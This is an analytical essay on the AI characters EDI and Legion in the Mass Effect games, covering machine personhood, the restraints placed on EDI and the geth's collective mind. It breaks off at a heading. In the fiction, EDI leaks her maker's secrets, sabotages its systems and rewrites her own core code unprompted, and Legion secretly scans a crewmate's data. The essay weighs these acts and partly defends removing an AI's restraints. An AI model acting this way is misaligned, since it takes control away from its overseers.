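# EDI and Legion in Mass Effect 2: AI crewmates and the question of machine personhood

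## The game, its artificial minds and its crew

*Mass Effect 2* is a science-fiction role-playing game released in January 2010 by the Canadian studio BioWare, the second in a trilogy that ran from 2007 to 2012. The player controls Commander Shepard, a human officer trying to stop a race of machines that wipes out civilisations. Two of the characters aboard Shepard's ship are also machines. EDI is the ship's AI, and her makers have restricted what she can do. Legion is a robot body that houses 1,183 programs of a machine people called the geth. Players and critics have argued ever since about whether EDI should be freed from her restrictions, whether a geth can have a soul, and whether it is worse to kill a dissenting group of geth or to rewrite them so that they agree.

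The series is unlikely to add much to its treatment of machine personhood. On 21 October 2026 BioWare announced that it was closing and that early work on the next Mass Effect was ending, according to Gamereactor's *EA shuts down BioWare and cancels the next Mass Effect* (2026). The geth were to have a large part in that game.

### Shepard, Cerberus and the Collectors

The game alternates between shooting and talking. On missions, the player controls Shepard from an over-the-shoulder view and gives orders to two crew members. Between missions, Shepard walks around the ship, the Normandy, and talks with people. The player chooses Shepard's sex, face, first name and military past. The story is set in the 22nd century, in a galaxy where humans are newcomers and the Citadel Council makes most of the laws.

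The main threat is the Reapers, ancient machines that return about every 50,000 years to destroy advanced life. In the first game, Shepard defeated one of them, Sovereign, and the geth army that fought for it. The second game opens with an unknown ship destroying the Normandy and killing Shepard. Cerberus, a human-supremacist organisation with a record of terrorism and illegal experiments, recovers the body and spends two years reviving Shepard. Its leader, the Illusive Man, wants Shepard to find out why whole human colonies are disappearing. The Council has refused to heed Shepard's warnings about the Reapers. In *Bioware's Mass Effect, by Jerome Winter*, a review of Winter's book on the trilogy, Nardi (2025) gives this refusal as the reason Shepard ends up with Cerberus. Cerberus also has the money, a rebuilt Normandy and the AI it installed on the ship.

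The kidnappers turn out to be the Collectors, an insect-like species that the Reapers turned into servants long ago. The Collectors are using the colonists' bodies as raw material for a new Reaper. Their base lies beyond a relay, a device for interstellar travel, and no ship that has gone through it has ever come back. Shepard has to put together a team that can go through it and survive.

The games critic Shamus Young (2015), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 18*, thought it "preposterous and inappropriate" to force the player to work for Cerberus, and pointed to Jack, a crew member whom Cerberus scientists tortured when she was a child. The complaint has some bearing on the machines, because Cerberus has a record of mistreating people it finds useful. It made EDI, and it will pay Shepard for Legion's inactive body.

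### How a character becomes a colleague

Gathering the team takes up most of the game. Its director, Casey Hudson, replied to the complaint that there was little story beyond that by saying that gathering the team was the story.

Most candidates have a recruitment mission, after which they move into one part of the ship. The player can visit them between missions, and new conversations open as the game goes on. At some point the character asks for help with a personal problem, such as a betrayal to avenge or a trial to face. This loyalty mission is optional, but skipping it makes the final mission harder. Young thinks the dialogue is at its best in loyalty missions because the writer knows exactly who will be there and whose life the mission concerns. On an ordinary late mission, the player might bring any two of twelve people, so the companions' lines are reduced to short remarks about the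 surroundings.

The player's preparations then affect who survives the final assault, which the characters call a suicide mission. If the player has not upgraded the ship's armour and shields, crew members can die before it lands. Inside the base, Shepard assigns jobs, and a character who is disloyal or badly suited to a job may die doing it or cause someone else's death. The first job sends a technical expert through a ventilation shaft, and Legion and the quarian engineer Tali are among the few who can survive it. Deaths are permanent, and if fewer than two squad members survive, Shepard dies too.

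Players seem to have felt these losses. GamesRadar+'s *Why Mass Effect 2 is one of the greatest games ever made* describes losing nearly the whole squad on a first attempt and compares each death to a punch in the gut. Leana Hafer, in PC Gamer's *Great moments in PC gaming*, thought no other game had made better use of branching paths, and remembered above all the death of the scientist Mordin, which resulted from Hafer's own decisions. Statistics from the 2021 remaster, released by BioWare's owner Electronic Arts, show that players usually kept the whole squad alive. Mordin had the lowest survival rate, at 90 percent, and the soldier Garrus the highest, at 98. These figures are weaker evidence of attachment than they seem, since players can reload an earlier save when someone dies or follow a guide from the start.

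Legion goes through nearly all of this on the same terms as the humans and aliens. It has a place on the ship, conversations, a loyalty mission, combat skills for the player to improve and a real chance of dying. By the end, a player has relied on it in combat and has probably worried about where to send it, whether or not they have formed any view about machine minds. This builds attachment through habit more than argument, and a player can become attached to Legion as a good sniper without believing that it is conscious.

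Legion arrives late, and a player can miss it. Shepard finds it on a derelict Reaper, where it shoots at the squad's attackers before one of them disables it. Shepard takes the body back to the Normandy, and the player can then sell it to Cerberus, leave it in storage, or switch it on and talk to it. Soon afterwards the Collectors board the ship and carry off most of its crew, and the captives start to die if Shepard spends time on other missions. A player who wants to save all of them has time only for Legion's loyalty mission. Destructoid's *Answers to my 'in the moment' Mass Effect 2 questions* was written by a player who finished the game without seeing Legion's story and took Legion for a minor hidden character until Hudson explained that it would matter in the sequel.

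EDI is on the ship from the moment Shepard takes command, so the player cannot miss meeting her, but she never joins the squad in this game. She has no recruitment or loyalty mission, and no mistake in the final assault can kill her individually. She appears as a voice and a blue hologram, and the player relies on her for information and for running much of the ship.

### Paragon, Renegade and saved choices

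Conversations use a dialogue wheel, a ring of short replies. Replies on the left generally prolong the conversation, while those on the right move it towards an end. Replies at the top tend to be polite or selfless, and those at the bottom hostile. At certain moments the player can also press a button to interrupt with an action, such as shoving someone or stepping in to help.

Many of these choices earn Paragon points, for roughly compassionate conduct, or Renegade points, for roughly ruthless conduct. The two scores rise separately, so a ruthless act does not cancel a kind one. High scores unlock extra replies that let Shepard charm or intimidate people into otherwise unavailable outcomes.

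According to Nardi, Winter sees real agency in this scheme because it lets players act on their own political, social and personal values. Winter also answers people who think games bring out the worst in players by citing BioWare data in which 92 percent of players chose Paragon options.

Young, in *Mass Effect Retrospective 9* (2015), is much less impressed. The points record what a player did, but judging the player "would require knowing why they're doing the thing they're doing." Young's example comes from a mission in the first game, on the planet Virmire, where allied soldiers attack the front of a base as a diversion while Shepard slips in at the back. The player can help the soldiers by drawing enemies away, which earns Paragon points on the assumption that Shepard is being altruistic. Young, playing a ruthless Shepard, drew the enemies in to earn experience points for killing them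 and still received the Paragon points.

Young raises a second difficulty in discussing Garrus's loyalty mission. High scores unlock later options, so a player has a reason to keep collecting one kind of point whatever the case at hand. Together these objections make the 92 percent much harder to interpret. It may reflect kindness, a sensible plan for unlocking the best replies, or a role that someone enjoys playing. SF Encyclopedia's *Mass Effect* remarks that a player of the first game can construct a role and start playing it "almost without conscious thought." The same uncertainty applies to anything a player does with EDI or Legion. The save file looks the same whether a player keeps Legion alive because letting it die seems wrong or because it is good with a rifle.

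A player who starts *Mass Effect 3* can load their save file from *Mass Effect 2*, which carries over who lived, who died and what Shepard decided. Legion, for example, returns if it survived, but appears as an enemy if the player sold it to Cerberus. If it died or the player never activated it, a program called the Geth VI, which looks like Legion but has none of its memories of Shepard, takes its place in the plot. In that case, the player can no longer make peace between the geth and the quarians, who created them.

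### VIs, AIs and the quarian-geth war

The name "Geth VI" draws on a distinction used throughout the series. A VI, or virtual intelligence, is interface software that can hold a natural-sounding conversation and may have a face and a personality, but is not self-aware. VIs are legal and common, and work as guides and office assistants. An AI is self-aware, learns, and makes its own decisions. Council law forbids making one without a licence, and most people in the setting fear them. In *Mass Effect Retrospective 39*, Young praises how seriously the first game took the taboos and regulations around AI, and thinks the third abandoned that seriousness by giving EDI a glamorous robot body. In the second game, EDI is an AI on a ship whose owner ignores the law, and restrictions that the crew call shackles keep EDI in check.

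The distinction is hard to apply because self-awareness isn't visible from outside, and a good VI talks like a person. A program can also move from one category to the other, and the geth are the setting's main example.

About 300 years before the first game, the quarians built the geth, whose name means "servant of the people" in the quarian language, as labourers and soldiers. They added safeguards to keep the programs from becoming conscious, and a single geth program is very simple. But geth share processing power, so they think better when more of them run together, and the quarians kept adding to the network. Eventually some of the geth began to ask about their own existence, including whether they had souls. The quarians treated this as a malfunction, then as a danger, and tried to shut all of them down. The geth fought back. Most of the quarians died in the war, and the survivors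 fled their homeworld, Rannoch, and have lived ever since as nomads in a fleet of patched-up ships. The geth did not chase them. Players of the 2007 game learned this history mainly from Tali, a quarian, and had little chance to hear the geth's side because nearly every geth they met was hostile. In the second game, Legion explains that those hostile geth were a breakaway minority, whom it calls heretics.

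The quarians initially broke none of the setting's laws. They built a permitted kind of machine and took precautions. The machine gradually became a prohibited kind as a side effect of being useful, and the first outward sign was a question its owners had good reason not to want to hear.

### Who wrote the machines

BioWare did not plan most of this from the beginning. Drew Karpyshyn, the lead writer of the first game and most of the second, told Kotaku Australia that Legion "was never originally planned" and that the geth were going to be pushed to the side. Players liked the geth, so the writers gave them a larger role. Partly because of this, the schedule and budget left too little room for a storyline about an insect species called the rachni. Cerberus also got a larger role after players took an interest in it. Young's *Mass Effect Retrospective 21* (2015) illustrates players' interest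 in the geth. Young had been waiting to hear their side of the war ever since Tali first told the quarian side.

Chris L'Etoile wrote Legion for *Mass Effect 2*. According to Giant Bomb, L'Etoile also wrote the geth's background lore and two other crew members, Ashley and Thane, and left BioWare when the second game was finished. Trick Weekes, then credited as Patrick, and Sylvia Feketekuty wrote Legion for *Mass Effect 3*. Weekes said the team wanted to avoid the usual robot with an essentially human brain, and liked the idea of a mind that forms by agreement among many programs.

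EDI's authorship is harder to establish. Hepler, a BioWare writer, wrote her for *Mass Effect 3*. On the second game, after a sudden transfer, Hepler wrote the in-game encyclopedia, planet descriptions and weapon text. The reason given for the transfer was that three of the six writers had just left and a fourth had broken a shoulder. Neither Hepler nor Giant Bomb names the person who wrote EDI's lines in *Mass Effect 2*. With so many writers involved, a difference between the second and third games in how a machine talks about itself may reflect character development or only a change of writer.

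## EDI: a ship's AI under restraint, and its release

EDI introduces herself when Shepard first boards the new Normandy. Her name is short for Enhanced Defense Intelligence, and Fextralife's *EDI* lists her role as the ship's electronic warfare defence. In a fight, she breaks into enemy computers and protects the Normandy's. She also advises Shepard over the radio on missions and gets the squad past most obstacles that it can't clear by shooting.

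According to TV Tropes' *Recap / Mass Effect 2*, part of a wiki about storytelling conventions, EDI tells Shepard early on that she can operate only the cyberwarfare equipment. She also admits that she has inactive hardware and subroutines whose purpose she does not know. Blocks on her databases also prevent her from disclosing a good deal of information about Cerberus.

Cerberus had reasons to restrain EDI. TV Tropes' *Characters / Mass Effect 2 Normandy Crew* describes several layers of programmed controls against rebellion in EDI, which Cerberus built partly with technology recovered from the Reaper Sovereign. Shepard does not learn of another reason until the third game. EDI began as a program on the Moon that Shepard had to destroy in the first game, after it took over drones and gun turrets and killed staff who were trying to disconnect it.

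Nearly everyone aboard still worries that EDI will turn on them, and the pilot, Jeff "Joker" Moreau, complains the most. According to Heroes Wiki, he calls her "ship cancer" and thinks the old Normandy managed well without an AI to tell him the airlock was ajar. They often quarrel over petty things. In an exchange quoted in All The Tropes' *Mass Effect 2/Tropes G-M*, EDI cites Cerberus regulations against getting grease on her bridge cameras, and Joker replies that "it" is just mad about its blurry footage. EDI watches him constantly, claiming that he works better under duress, and wants him fired after he threatens the AI core in what he insists was a joke.

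Heroes Wiki calls the shackled EDI "a soulless machine" and has her emotions develop after her release. That is hard to reconcile with its own account of her trying to get Joker fired. She already teases people, takes offence and minds what happens to her while she is shackled. Removing the shackles changes what she can do, but it is much less clear that it makes her a person.

### The Collector attack

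EDI's release comes late in the game. Shepard has found a Reaper identification device that should let the Normandy pass safely through the relay to the Collectors' base. While the crew install it, Shepard and the squad leave by shuttle. A virus in the device disables the ship and gives away its position. The Collectors board the ship, where the remaining crew have little chance against them, and the player takes control of Joker.

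EDI tells Joker to reach the AI core and remove her restraints, then go down to engineering and restart the drive. He must do this while the Collectors drag the crew away. Joker has a disease that makes his bones brittle, and he walks with a limp. In *Sick, Slow, Cyborg*, a study of disability in the series, Jerreat-Poole points out that a player used to sprinting as Shepard cannot run here, and that moving too fast at one staircase means walking into a monster.

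Joker grumbles on his way to plug EDI in. In a line reproduced in Kidadl's *34 Mass Effect Quotes From The Military Science Fiction Franchise*, he imagines future humans blaming him for their enslavement "because he plugged in the overlord." Once he has plugged her in, EDI opens the airlocks against the boarders and flies the ship to safety.

The player cannot refuse to free EDI. The sequence has no dialogue wheel, no Paragon or Renegade option and no other way to save the ship. If Joker dies, the game reloads and the player tries again. A player who objects can put off the mission that leads to the attack, but cannot finish the game without it.

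Everyone who completes *Mass Effect 2* has freed EDI, so her release is not a moral choice in the way that selling Legion to Cerberus is, and we cannot infer from it what any player thinks of her. Players do decide how Shepard talks to her, and Shepard can treat her as equipment throughout.

Joker has little choice either. He needs a ship that can fight, and only EDI can make it fight. Nobody in the scene concludes that she deserves her freedom. Because the game offers no alternative, even a player who would have voted against releasing her has to do it, playing as Joker, who walks with a limp and trusted her least of the crew.

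### What she does once free

Joker starts calling EDI "she" instead of "it". EDI, who had always called him "Mr. Moreau", first calls him "Jeff" just after the Collectors have taken the crew. Miranda Lawson, the senior Cerberus officer aboard, is displeased to find EDI unshackled. EDI replies that the crew are her friends and that she wouldn't hurt them even without the blocks that prevent it, which implies that some of the blocks are still in place.

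EDI compares her new condition to taking off gloves after wearing them all her life, and she calls parts of the ship her body. With the crew gone, she does most of their jobs in the last part of the game, though she and Joker agree that the Normandy flies better when they work together. According to the games wiki Gamicus, she keeps the control Joker gave her but is usually content to advise the people who fly and maintain the ship.

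She also starts talking about her makers, Cerberus. "Jeff's actions have released the blocks on my databases," she tells Shepard in a transcript of her later conversations in *Mass Effect 2*, and she offers full disclosure on several subjects. Cerberus works in isolated cells, each under one operator, whose members can't recognise those of other cells. It has about 150 agents and operators in three cells, and never runs more than a dozen operations because the Illusive Man likes to supervise them personally. It takes in several billion credits a year from legitimate businesses and, apparently, from wealthy backers in the human military industry. It also encouraged the human Alliance to develop the first Normandy with an alien species, the turians, then built the second from copies of the plans.

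Joker interrupts to say that the Illusive Man still gets royalties for inventing the paper clip. "That is a joke, Shepard," EDI explains. She says much the same about her own jokes, which tend to alarm people. She tells Joker, for example, that she enjoys the sight of humans on their knees.

The disclosures show that the shackles had two functions. They limited what EDI could control, which might protect the people aboard, and they put blocks on her databases, which protected Cerberus but did nothing for a crew that feared a rebellious AI.

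### Was the fear mistaken?

These events suggest a simple argument that people were wrong to fear what a free AI would do. They restrained EDI because of that fear, but when an emergency led to her release, she used her new power to help them.

The scene is weak evidence about machines because a writer chose the outcome, and could have had EDI open the airlocks on Joker instead. In the game's history, EDI developed from a program on the Moon that had killed people. The program arguably acted in self-defence, since they were trying to disconnect it, but a crew that knew the story would have had good reason to keep EDI shackled.

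The circumstances of the release weaken the argument further, because EDI and Joker had the same enemy during the attack. An AI that cared only about its own survival would also have asked for the ship at that moment and thrown the Collectors out just as promptly. Her behaviour in the following weeks is better evidence, because she goes on helping after the danger has passed. But the remaining blocks make even that hard to interpret. EDI says friendship would be enough without them, and she may well be right, but nobody removes them in the second game, so her claim is untested.

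Cerberus had good reason to fear what EDI would do without her shackles. Once free, she gave Shepard Cerberus's secrets, and she left the organization before the third game. When Cerberus tried to seize the ship by remote control, she blocked the attempt and filled its data storage with seven zettabytes of pornography. Most players would probably say that Cerberus deserved it. Still, the shackles had been doing what Cerberus wanted, and after their removal EDI was loyal to someone else.

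*Overlord*, an add-on released later in 2010, raises a different worry, that something could hijack EDI. A Cerberus experiment connects a gifted mathematician's brain to a computer system, creating a hybrid mind that tries to spread to other machines. If Shepard takes too long to stop it, it takes over EDI against her will. Her good character can't prevent this. The more of the ship she runs, the more an intruder gains by capturing her, so the crew would have a reason to limit what she controls even if they trusted her completely.

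A better argument for releasing EDI, which doesn't depend on her turning out well, is that the restraints were dangerous too. With full control of the ship, she might have acted before the Collectors took the crew, but she had to wait for Joker, who couldn't run, to unshackle her. This supports giving her more control, but the same argument would apply to a very good autopilot, so it doesn't settle whether she is a person.

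### A body, and a change to her own code

The third game addresses that question more directly. On Mars, Shepard's squad recovers the body of Dr. Eva Coré, a Cerberus robot that had passed as a human woman. It attacks EDI while she is scanning it, but she defeats it and takes control of the body. She still exists mainly in the ship, but can now fight in the squad. According to WhatCulture's *Ranking Every Mass Effect Squadmate Ever*, players took her on 13 percent of missions on average and Tali on 7.8 percent, although Tali joins much later.

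For much of the game, EDI asks Shepard about human behaviour, and one of these conversations is about self-preservation. Shepard asks whether she thinks submission is preferable to extinction. She begins to recite her primary function, breaks off, and says that she disagrees. She then says she will change her self-preservation code. She says the Reapers are devoted only to their own survival and that she finds them repulsive. She would risk her existence for Joker, who "freed me from a state of servitude," and she says that "my core programming should reflect that."

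EDI seems most like a person here because of the order of events. She notices that her code conflicts with her concern for Joker, decides which of them she endorses, and edits the code to match, without anyone commanding the change. The fan site *Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* (2020) calls the conversation crucial because it shows EDI rewriting her core code independently, which the Reapers cannot do.

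There are reasons to be cautious about EDI's new priority. She is generous to Joker, who freed her because he would otherwise have lost the ship. TV Tropes treats the exchange as one of a Paragon Shepard's lessons to her, so the player's replies partly shaped her new priority, though people also pick up values from their friends. An AI that can revise its priorities out of affection might also revise them for a worse reason, which shackles are meant to prevent.

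Shepard responds that EDI seems to have found "a little humanity." In the third game, EDI says she has come to identify as human. Shepard means the compliment kindly, but it makes resemblance to humans the test of personhood, and EDI had already formed friendships and made jokes throughout Mass Effect 2, when she appeared only as a blue sphere.

### The romance with Joker

EDI's new body looks like a metal fashion model. Shamus Young concludes that BioWare designed the character "fanservice-first". He points out that the robot's feet have built-in high heels, so a machine meant to pass as human could never be seen barefoot.

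EDI and Joker become a couple if the player encourages it. A Kotaku critic counts EDI among the series' sharpest and funniest characters and finds her attempt to work out what being a person means fascinating. But the critic complains that large parts of her story seem "reverse-engineered" for the relationship, which makes it hard to feel that her introspection is for her own sake. The critic also finds that the tone swings between Joker's excitement about a sexy robot and a serious attempt to show two people who care about each other.

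*Posthuman = Postgender?* (2014), an article in the German game-studies journal Paidia, traces the problem back to the second game, where a ship's computer already had a woman's voice and female pronouns for no strong reason. The busty body then sexualises her, and pairing her with a man leaves her "safely contained within heterosexual standards." In *A Horrible Interspecies Awkwardness Thing*, Zekany (2016) examines desire for nonhuman others across the series and asks whether such romances exaggerate sexual difference or make it unintelligible. EDI could have made it unintelligible, since a mind spread through a warship has no obvious sex, but BioWare gave her a sexualised female body.

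People objectified EDI even before she had a body. A poster on Steam Community (2023) names the communications specialist Samantha Traynor as the first to do so. Traynor remarks on EDI's sexy voice without realising that EDI understands every word. When she finds out, she apologises to EDI as she would to a person.

The romance has defenders, including some of the same critics. WhatCulture calls it touching. Young dislikes the body but enjoys the couple's banter and thinks the story gives Joker some needed depth. Young would also like BioWare to write more romances between crew members, finding them less creepy than those between a crew member and the commander.

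The Paidia article goes further and calls the relationship innovative. It argues that Joker depends on EDI for guidance and protection, that their minds and skills suit each other, and that the game never ridicules the idea of intimacy between a human and an android. The last claim is too strong. Jack, another former squadmate, tells EDI that she now looks like a sex-bot, and Shepard can overhear Joker asking the scientist Mordin how to sleep with her without breaking any bones. But some of the humor comes from EDI herself. When Joker assures her that she needn't conform to a feminine ideal to impress him, she tells him she doesn't believe him.

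### The ending that kills her

At the end of the trilogy, Shepard meets the intelligence behind the Reapers, which claims that organic beings and the machines they create will always come into conflict. Young thinks, with good reason, that Joker and EDI badly undercut the revelations at this point. If the player has brought the two together, the Normandy's human pilot and its AI are a couple, which is a counterexample to the claim.

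Shepard then has three main options. Control puts Shepard in command of the Reapers. Synthesis merges organic and synthetic life throughout the galaxy. Destroy wipes out the Reapers and all other synthetic beings, including EDI and the geth.

In Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*, the critic Katherine Cross adopts a partner's description of the ending's choices as "choose-your-colour genocide." Destroy exterminates whole peoples, Control comes close to slavery, and Synthesis alters everyone's body whether or not they object. Cross is answering the Fanbyte critic Kenneth Shepard, who defended the ending for refusing players a fantasy without sacrifice and argued that a crisis as big as the Reaper invasion demands compromises.

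Cross held a similar opinion in 2012 but came to think it misdescribes the series. Throughout the three games, players can usually find an option that saves nearly everyone. The ending, however, makes them destroy a species or a way of life, and nothing in the script challenges the decision or treats it as a moral struggle.

Both critics' arguments depend on EDI being a person. If she is only equipment, the Normandy loses just a computer in the Destroy ending, and there is no hard compromise for Kenneth Shepard to admire. They disagree about whether the game takes her death seriously enough, and Cross has the stronger argument, at least for the ending as first released. The later Extended Cut makes a small correction by including EDI's name on the ship's memorial wall among the people the crew lost.

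The same addition has EDI narrate the Synthesis ending, in which she declares that she is alive. The Paidia article describes her and Joker there as "a posthuman Adam and Eve." The timing is odd, because she had already chosen what she would die for while she was wholly a machine. Shepard can survive only in the Destroy ending, so players who want to keep the commander alive have to choose an ending in which EDI dies.

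## Legion: a collective mind and the question about the soul

Legion admires EDI and disapproves of her shackles. Its own mind depends on many programs working together, and it wonders how she stays stable while handling every function of the Normandy by herself.

According to the Mass Effect Wiki, an ordinary platform holds about a hundred geth programs and Legion's holds 1,183, enough for it to speak and to work alone among organic beings. Plates on its head move like eyebrows so that people can read its reactions. No single program is in charge or is Legion by itself. The programs share data until they agree, and Legion then speaks as "we".

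Sylvia Feketekuty, one of Legion's writers on the third game, called it an "anonymous collective going out on its own" in Webber and Griliopoulos's *Ten Things Video Games Can Teach Us* (2017). Legion can rejoin the other geth at will and otherwise runs in something like an offline mode. Wood, in a 2018 column for ITBusiness.ca, compares the geth mothership to a cloud server, each platform to a computer and each geth to a file. This explains how geth move between bodies, but unlike a geth, a file does nothing until something opens it. A committee whose members are each too simple to hold a conversation is a closer comparison.

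When Shepard asks the geth for its name, it answers "Geth". Shepard keeps rephrasing the question until EDI quotes Mark 5:9, in which a man possessed by demons tells Jesus, "My name is Legion: for we are many." The geth identifies the verse, accepts it as "an appropriate metaphor" and introduces itself as Legion, "a terminal of the geth". According to TV Tropes, it never uses the name for itself again.

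### Selling it or switching it on

That conversation happens only if the player has not sold Legion to Cerberus or left it switched off under guard in the ship's AI core. Cerberus wants the body because intact geth are rare. At one point in development, the player could also abandon Legion on the derelict Reaper, and the text of a message about that choice is still in the game's files.

At this point, Shepard knows little about the geth except that it has helped the squad once and addressed Shepard by name and rank. That suggests it is friendly, but a well-programmed gun turret could also tell Shepard from an enemy.

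One can argue against selling Legion to Cerberus without deciding whether it is a person. Keeping it in storage leaves that question open, and talking to it under guard might answer it. Selling it ends the inquiry, because the player loses its conversations and loyalty mission, and the enemy it becomes in the third game behaves just like an ordinary Cerberus sniper. Activating Legion is risky, since a hostile geth in the AI core could do a lot of damage, but the player can avoid that risk by leaving it switched off.

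### Who asks about the soul

Neither game contains the scene many players remember, in which Legion asks Tali, "Does this unit have a soul?" and she answers yes as their peoples make peace. Most parts of that scene do appear in the games.

In *Mass Effect 2*, if Shepard prompts it, Legion plays a recording from the geth's shared memory in which an early geth haltingly asks its quarian master a question that TV Tropes quotes as "Do these units have a soul?" Legion never asks the question itself. It adds that geth had asked before, but this was the first time the question frightened the quarians.

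This makes it harder to treat the question as the moment the geth became self-aware. The quarians had heard it before and carried on as usual, perhaps thinking the machines had picked up the phrase from their owners. By the time of the recording, that explanation evidently no longer reassured them.

In *Mass Effect 3*, the scene depends on the player. Legion wants to send the other geth an upgrade based on Reaper code while the quarian fleet is attacking them. If Shepard refuses to allow it, Legion turns on Shepard and Tali stabs it. As it shuts down, it begins to ask her, "does this... unit... have...", and Tali, in tears, says yes. If Tali is dead, a quarian admiral shoots Legion before it can ask the question.

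If Shepard makes peace, Tali gives the answer without being asked, and Legion replies, "I know, Tali. But thank you." Wood's column and an essay in Goomba Stomp both describe Legion asking the question in this version, but the dialogue on TV Tropes contradicts them. Both pieces combine the question from the ending in which Shepard lets the geth die with the reconciliation from the peaceful ending.

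The mistake changes what Tali's answer about the soul means. In the remembered scene, a machine asks its maker for recognition and receives it. In the actual peace scene, Legion has already reached its own conclusion and thanks Tali for agreeing. In the other ending, Tali answers yes just after helping to ensure that the geth will die.

Wood does have the wording right. The early geth says "these units" and Legion says "this unit", so both familiar versions of the line are genuine.

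### The armour and the quarrel

The early geth never explains what it means by a soul. It could be asking whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, or whether it has moral standing, meaning that its owners can wrong it. It could also mean a soul in the religious sense, as something that comes from a god or survives the body. Until Mass Effect, the Goomba Stomp writer, who was raised as an atheist, thought of a soul as a cartoonish ghost and assumed there was no such thing.

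The usual evidence for Legion's consciousness is a piece of Shepard's old armour, which it has welded to itself. The geth sent Legion to find Shepard after the first Normandy was destroyed. Soldiers on the colony of Eden Prime shot a hole in Legion, and it searched more than a dozen other worlds before reaching the wreck and taking the armour. When Shepard asks why it used that piece, Legion says, "There was a hole." Shepard then asks why it didn't repair itself sooner, or with something else. Legion hesitates and says, "No data available."

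In GameBanshee's *Mass Effect Series Interview*, BioWare explained the armour by saying that Legion probably saw Shepard as a "kindred spirit" and that, like many organic beings, it isn't always sure why it does things. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the designers originally added the armour to the concept art for fun. A viewer commenting on the video essay *How Mass Effect Wastes The Geth* laments that someone not involved in writing Legion pushed the idea forward. Shamus Young is glad that the writers left the armour unexplained.

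Legion's failure to explain why it took the armour is weak evidence of an inner life, because any program that keeps poor records will have gaps. Legion's case is stranger, though, because geth act by consensus, so 1,183 programs presumably agreed to take it. Either Legion knows why and won't say, or its programs can agree on something for reasons they can't report. People do both. Legion hesitates in the same way in the third game, when Shepard notices that it favours the rifle an early geth used against the quarians. Sentiment is a reasonable guess, though none of this proves that Legion feels anything.

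The Geth VI, which replaces Legion in the third game, wears a hologram of the armour without knowing why Legion took it. TV Tropes describes it as colder than Legion and notes that it never mentions beauty or souls. The armour therefore means little without the two-year search that led Legion to it.

We learn more about moral standing from Legion's quarrel with Tali. After both have completed their loyalty missions, Tali catches Legion scanning her omni-tool, a wearable computer, for information about the quarian fleet to send to the geth. Legion says it is warning them about quarian experiments and plans for an attack. If Shepard sides with Tali, Shepard loses Legion's loyalty, though a later conversation can restore it. If Shepard resolves the dispute without taking sides, Legion agrees not to send the data, and Tali offers it some unclassified information about the fleet.

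Tali has a real grievance because Legion spied on a crewmate. Legion has a serious reason too, and the quarians do attack the geth in the next game. The compromise shows that each can make a claim on the other. Legion gives up something it wants because Tali objects, and she responds with a concession she would have no reason to offer a malfunctioning scanner.

A sceptic could reply that software can bargain without anyone owing it anything. Legion lends this some support when it says, "Anger is an organic response," and adds that geth understand the theory but don't experience it. If that is true, Shepard can't hurt Legion's feelings by siding with Tali, and Legion's moral standing would have to rest on its aims and its concern for other geth. But I'm cautious about accepting the denial, because Legion doesn't always report its own motives accurately.

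The religious meaning fits the geth least well. Legion says of the quarians, "Our gods disowned us," but the quarians were engineers who could at best have told the geth what they had built. The geth can also outlive a body by ordinary technical means, moving their programs to another one. Yet when Legion spreads itself among the other geth at the end of its story, and Shepard asks whether it is still there, their new spokesman says that it is dead. Its programs may well continue, but no longer as the particular group that called itself Legion.

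### Functionalism, Descartes and the demons

Webber and Griliopoulos discuss whether the geth fit functionalism, a theory of mind associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The theory defines a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and leads to distress and efforts to escape. Neurons can fill that role, and circuits could too. The geth look like a good fit because the same programs can run in a server or a walking platform.

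However, in "The Nature of Mental States" (1967), Putnam added the condition that a thing that feels pain can't be made of parts that each feel pain in their own right. He wanted to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. Legion can probably meet this condition in the second game, where each program is very simple. But if the upgrade in the third game turns each program into a full mind, a platform holding a hundred of them may fail it, as the swarm does.

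Functionalism also implies, awkwardly, that Legion is angry if some state in it does everything that anger does, whatever Legion tells Shepard. Anyone who thinks that a system could have such a state and still feel nothing will find this unconvincing, and no scene in the games could settle the disagreement.

Thomas Faller's essay "We Are Legion" (2016) compares the geth's growing self-awareness with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", and connects it to a right to be accepted as an individual. The comparison suits the early geth, who were beginning to reflect on their own existence. But Descartes's argument gives certainty only to the thinker, so it can't reassure a quarian who hears a geth ask about its soul and doubts that the geth is thinking at all. The argument also begins with "I", and a mind that says "we" has either skipped that step or shown that thinking doesn't require an "I".

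The Dutch theologian Frank Bosman, in *Gaming and the Divine* (2019), treats Legion's name as one of the series' many explicit references to Christian tradition. TechRaptor finds others, including the geth's talk of their creators and the promises of salvation in their story, and TV Tropes notes that a character named after demons ends up sacrificing itself for its people. The biblical parallel is only partial, however. In Mark's story, demons have invaded a man, and Jesus cures him by driving them out. Legion's programs haven't taken anyone's body, because the geth built the platform for them. EDI uses the verse to describe many minds in one body, and Legion accepts it only as a metaphor.

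### Whether the geth are alive

A year before the third game came out, *A Matter of Life and Geth* (Young, 2011) quoted a less scholarly version of this argument from a reader called Cody211282, who compared a geth to a computer and a living thing to a dog. The commenter loved both but considered only the dog alive. Cody211282 argued that software dictates what geth do, and that Legion itself blames a computer glitch for the heretics' decision to follow the Reapers.

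Young agreed that a geth isn't alive but thought it should have at least some human rights, because being a person depends on intellect and not on "construction methods". To test the view that persons must be organic, Young imagined an ordinary computer made of neurons, a robot with an organic brain, and a synthetic brain that works exactly like a human one. These cases separate the material from the design, so anyone who holds that view has to say which one matters.

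One reader, Aergoth, answered the point about software by comparing it to the bodily processes and brain chemistry that people don't control either. Another, theLameBrain, objected to the terms of the debate, noting that a tree is alive but nobody asks for its opinion. Kaeltik offered a definition of life from the biologist Radu Popa that would include some AI and exclude viruses. These replies suggest that "alive" is the wrong word, because a geth could fail every biological test for life and still not want to be switched off.

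Young's other, harder question was why the geth wish to survive, since intelligence alone needn't bring that wish. Young thought BioWare had followed the usual science-fiction habit of giving machines animal drives as soon as they can think. This weakens the geth as an example, because players may sympathise with them mainly for wanting what we want.

Readers also joked that the geth would like to be left alone to play video games. An add-on for Mass Effect 2 had already provided Legion's gaming profile. It shows that Legion has successfully challenged several accusations of cheating, accepted a suspension for taunting, and spent 75 hours on a dating game with a score rated "Hopeless". Legion also made a large donation through a game raising money for Eden Prime, where soldiers had shot it. One of Young's readers rightly called the profile a gag, though the donation is rather in character.

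### From "we" to "I"

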